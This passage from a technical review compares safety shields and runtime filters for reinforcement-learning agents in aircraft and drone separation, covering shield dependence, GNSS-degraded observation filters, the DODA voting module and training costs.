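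Haroon and colleagues found that PPO worked badly with their shield, the opposite of Hamilton and colleagues' result. On the pendulum, PPO's longest average wait was about 0.09 seconds, compared with 0.397 seconds for DQN. They suggest that PPO cannot make good use of rare, very large penalties, which off-policy algorithms can store and replay. The best algorithm for shielded training may therefore depend on the reward.

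### How far this carries over to aircraft

The same basic mechanism should apply to aircraft. An aircraft agent that records its proposed actions and receives no penalty when the shield intervenes has the same incentive to rely on the shield as a spacecraft or quadrotor agent. The size of the effect is much harder to predict.

Agents may depend less on a shield when trained with a reward like AAM-Gym's, which penalises aircraft for being within 3,000 metres of each other. A shield that enforces 150 metres of separation leaves almost all of that penalty in place, so the agent still has a reason to keep its distance. The docking agents had no similar incentive to limit their speed unless their reward included a safety penalty.

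All of these experiments involved one learning vehicle. Interventions are also harder to interpret with several aircraft, because a shield may correct one aircraft when another flew badly. A penalty would then punish the wrong agent. This could help explain why the drones in the Layered Safe MARL study reached far fewer waypoints when they were penalized for every correction.

Aircraft that share a policy may all depend on the shield in the same way. An agent trained among shielded neighbours has learned from encounters in which they braked in time, and a fault that disabled every shield would remove that behaviour from all of them at once. An airliner would have less chance to recover than a quadrotor, because its mistakes can become irreversible minutes before a loss of separation. Developers should therefore test shielded agents in a simulator with the shield off for one aircraft, then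 for all.

### Adding a shield after training

An agent can also train without a shield, violate separation in a simulator, and get a shield only afterwards. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* tests this with drones that rely on satellite navigation. The researchers trained a speed-control policy with PPO using accurate positions, then tested it in simulated traffic with about 65 drones per episode and position errors chosen to hide danger. A near mid-air collision (NMAC) here means two drones coming within 100 metres of each other.

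At the worst setting, the errors could reach 60 metres along each axis and 2 metres per second in speed. Two drones 90 metres apart could then appear 210 metres apart. A shield that relied on these positions would detect no danger, although an NMAC had already occurred.

Both filters in the study therefore begin by working out the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the reported positions. If a filter assumes 70 per cent of the maximum error, it moves each drone 42 metres towards the other, bringing them up to 84 metres closer. The action filter then checks the policy's proposed action against a barrier function and replaces it if necessary. The observation filter gives the more dangerous positions to the policy and uses the action the policy selects.

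The action filter made almost no difference to the number of NMACs, even at its most cautious setting, where it overrode up to 100 per cent of the policy's actions. The table gives average NMACs per episode for the observation filter, which assumed 70 per cent of the maximum error.

| Actual error, as a share of the maximum | No filter | Observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.02 |
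| 50% | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 75% | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 0.67 | 0.08 |

The observation filter reduced NMACs by about 90 per cent, averaged over all the error levels. It seems to have increased them when positions were accurate, but this could be due to chance, because 100 episodes at these rates contain only about two NMACs without the filter and eight with it. When the filter was set for only 10 per cent of the maximum error, it gave little protection against errors of 25 per cent or more.

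The researchers attribute the difference to the time horizons of the action filter and the policy. The filter checks one second ahead, while the policy has learned sequences of speed changes that resolve a conflict over a longer period, so overriding one action can spoil the whole sequence. They point out that an action filter can offer a formal guarantee that does not depend on the policy. However, the NMACs in these tests suggest that the guarantee's assumptions did not hold. For example, the filter predicts each drone's next position as if its neighbour would hold its speed, but the neighbour is also changing speed.

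### Wrong inputs during training

Position errors can also affect what a shielded agent learns. If the errors hide a dangerous encounter, the shield does not intervene, so the agent receives no intervention penalty. A simulator can still penalise the loss of separation because it has the true positions. On real aircraft, the reward may be calculated from the same faulty positions that the shield uses, so the agent could learn to treat a dangerous action as safe.

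Other errors make traffic look closer than it is. The shield then intervenes unnecessarily, and the penalties teach the agent to keep too far away. A developer who trains with real aircraft would therefore need an independent measurement of separation, at least to correct the reward after each flight.

### DODA

An earlier add-on works without a model of safe actions. In *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance*, Guo, Brittain and Wei (2021) tested a D2MAV-A agent trained in one simple sector in three others. Their module, DODA, makes five copies of the agent's observation and adds a different random error to each. For each copy, it runs the network five times with 20 per cent of the units in two layers switched off at random, and draws one action from the results. The aircraft then takes the action drawn most often.

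The table gives the average number of aircraft per episode that came within 3 nautical miles of another, out of 30, over 50 episodes.

| Sector | Agent alone | Random errors only | Switched-off units only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5.40 | 1.40 | 2.79 | 2.40 |
| First new layout | 4.31 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Second new layout | 6.52 | 4.60 | 3.80 | 4.95 |

Voting helped in every sector, but combining the two methods was never the best choice. The benefit of voting was generally larger in heavier traffic, where the number of aircraft losing separation in the first new layout fell from 11.2 to 0.8.

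DODA never checks whether an action is safe, so it is not a shield. If the agent makes the same mistake for most of the altered observations, the mistaken action wins the vote. In the second new layout, about one aircraft in six still lost separation. Guo and colleagues suggest using the module while an agent adapts to a new sector, when it could reduce early violations. They did not test it during further learning, and PPO would have to account for executed actions coming from the vote rather than directly from its policy.

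### Comparing the two approaches

The two approaches differ most in how many violations occur during training. In the quadrotor study, training with a shield reduced the share of steps in violation from at least 67 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. A shield added after training prevents none of these violations, which are acceptable in a simulator but not with real aircraft.

The difference in final safety depends on whether the shield stays on after training. Neither group of quadrotor agents had any violations in testing with the shield on, but both did with it off. Without it, the agents trained with the shield and small penalties also could no longer follow the path.

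Training with the shield may improve performance, because the agent learns to work with its corrections. The best shielded quadrotor agents had a return of 214, compared with 210 for the best agents that received the shield only after training. This difference is well within the spread of the results. In Hamilton and colleagues' docking tests with the shield on, PPO agents trained with the shield and a penalty docked more often than agents trained without the shield in six of eight comparisons. In one of the other two, they docked in 73 per cent of tests, compared with 91 per cent for agents trained without the shield.

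A shield can also increase the computing time that training takes. Each simulated step took the quadrotor agents about five times as long with the shield and the other changes. Some of the shielded agents reached a return of 200 in 40% as many steps, so they would still have needed about twice the computing time. On real aircraft, needing fewer steps would matter more, because every step requires flying.
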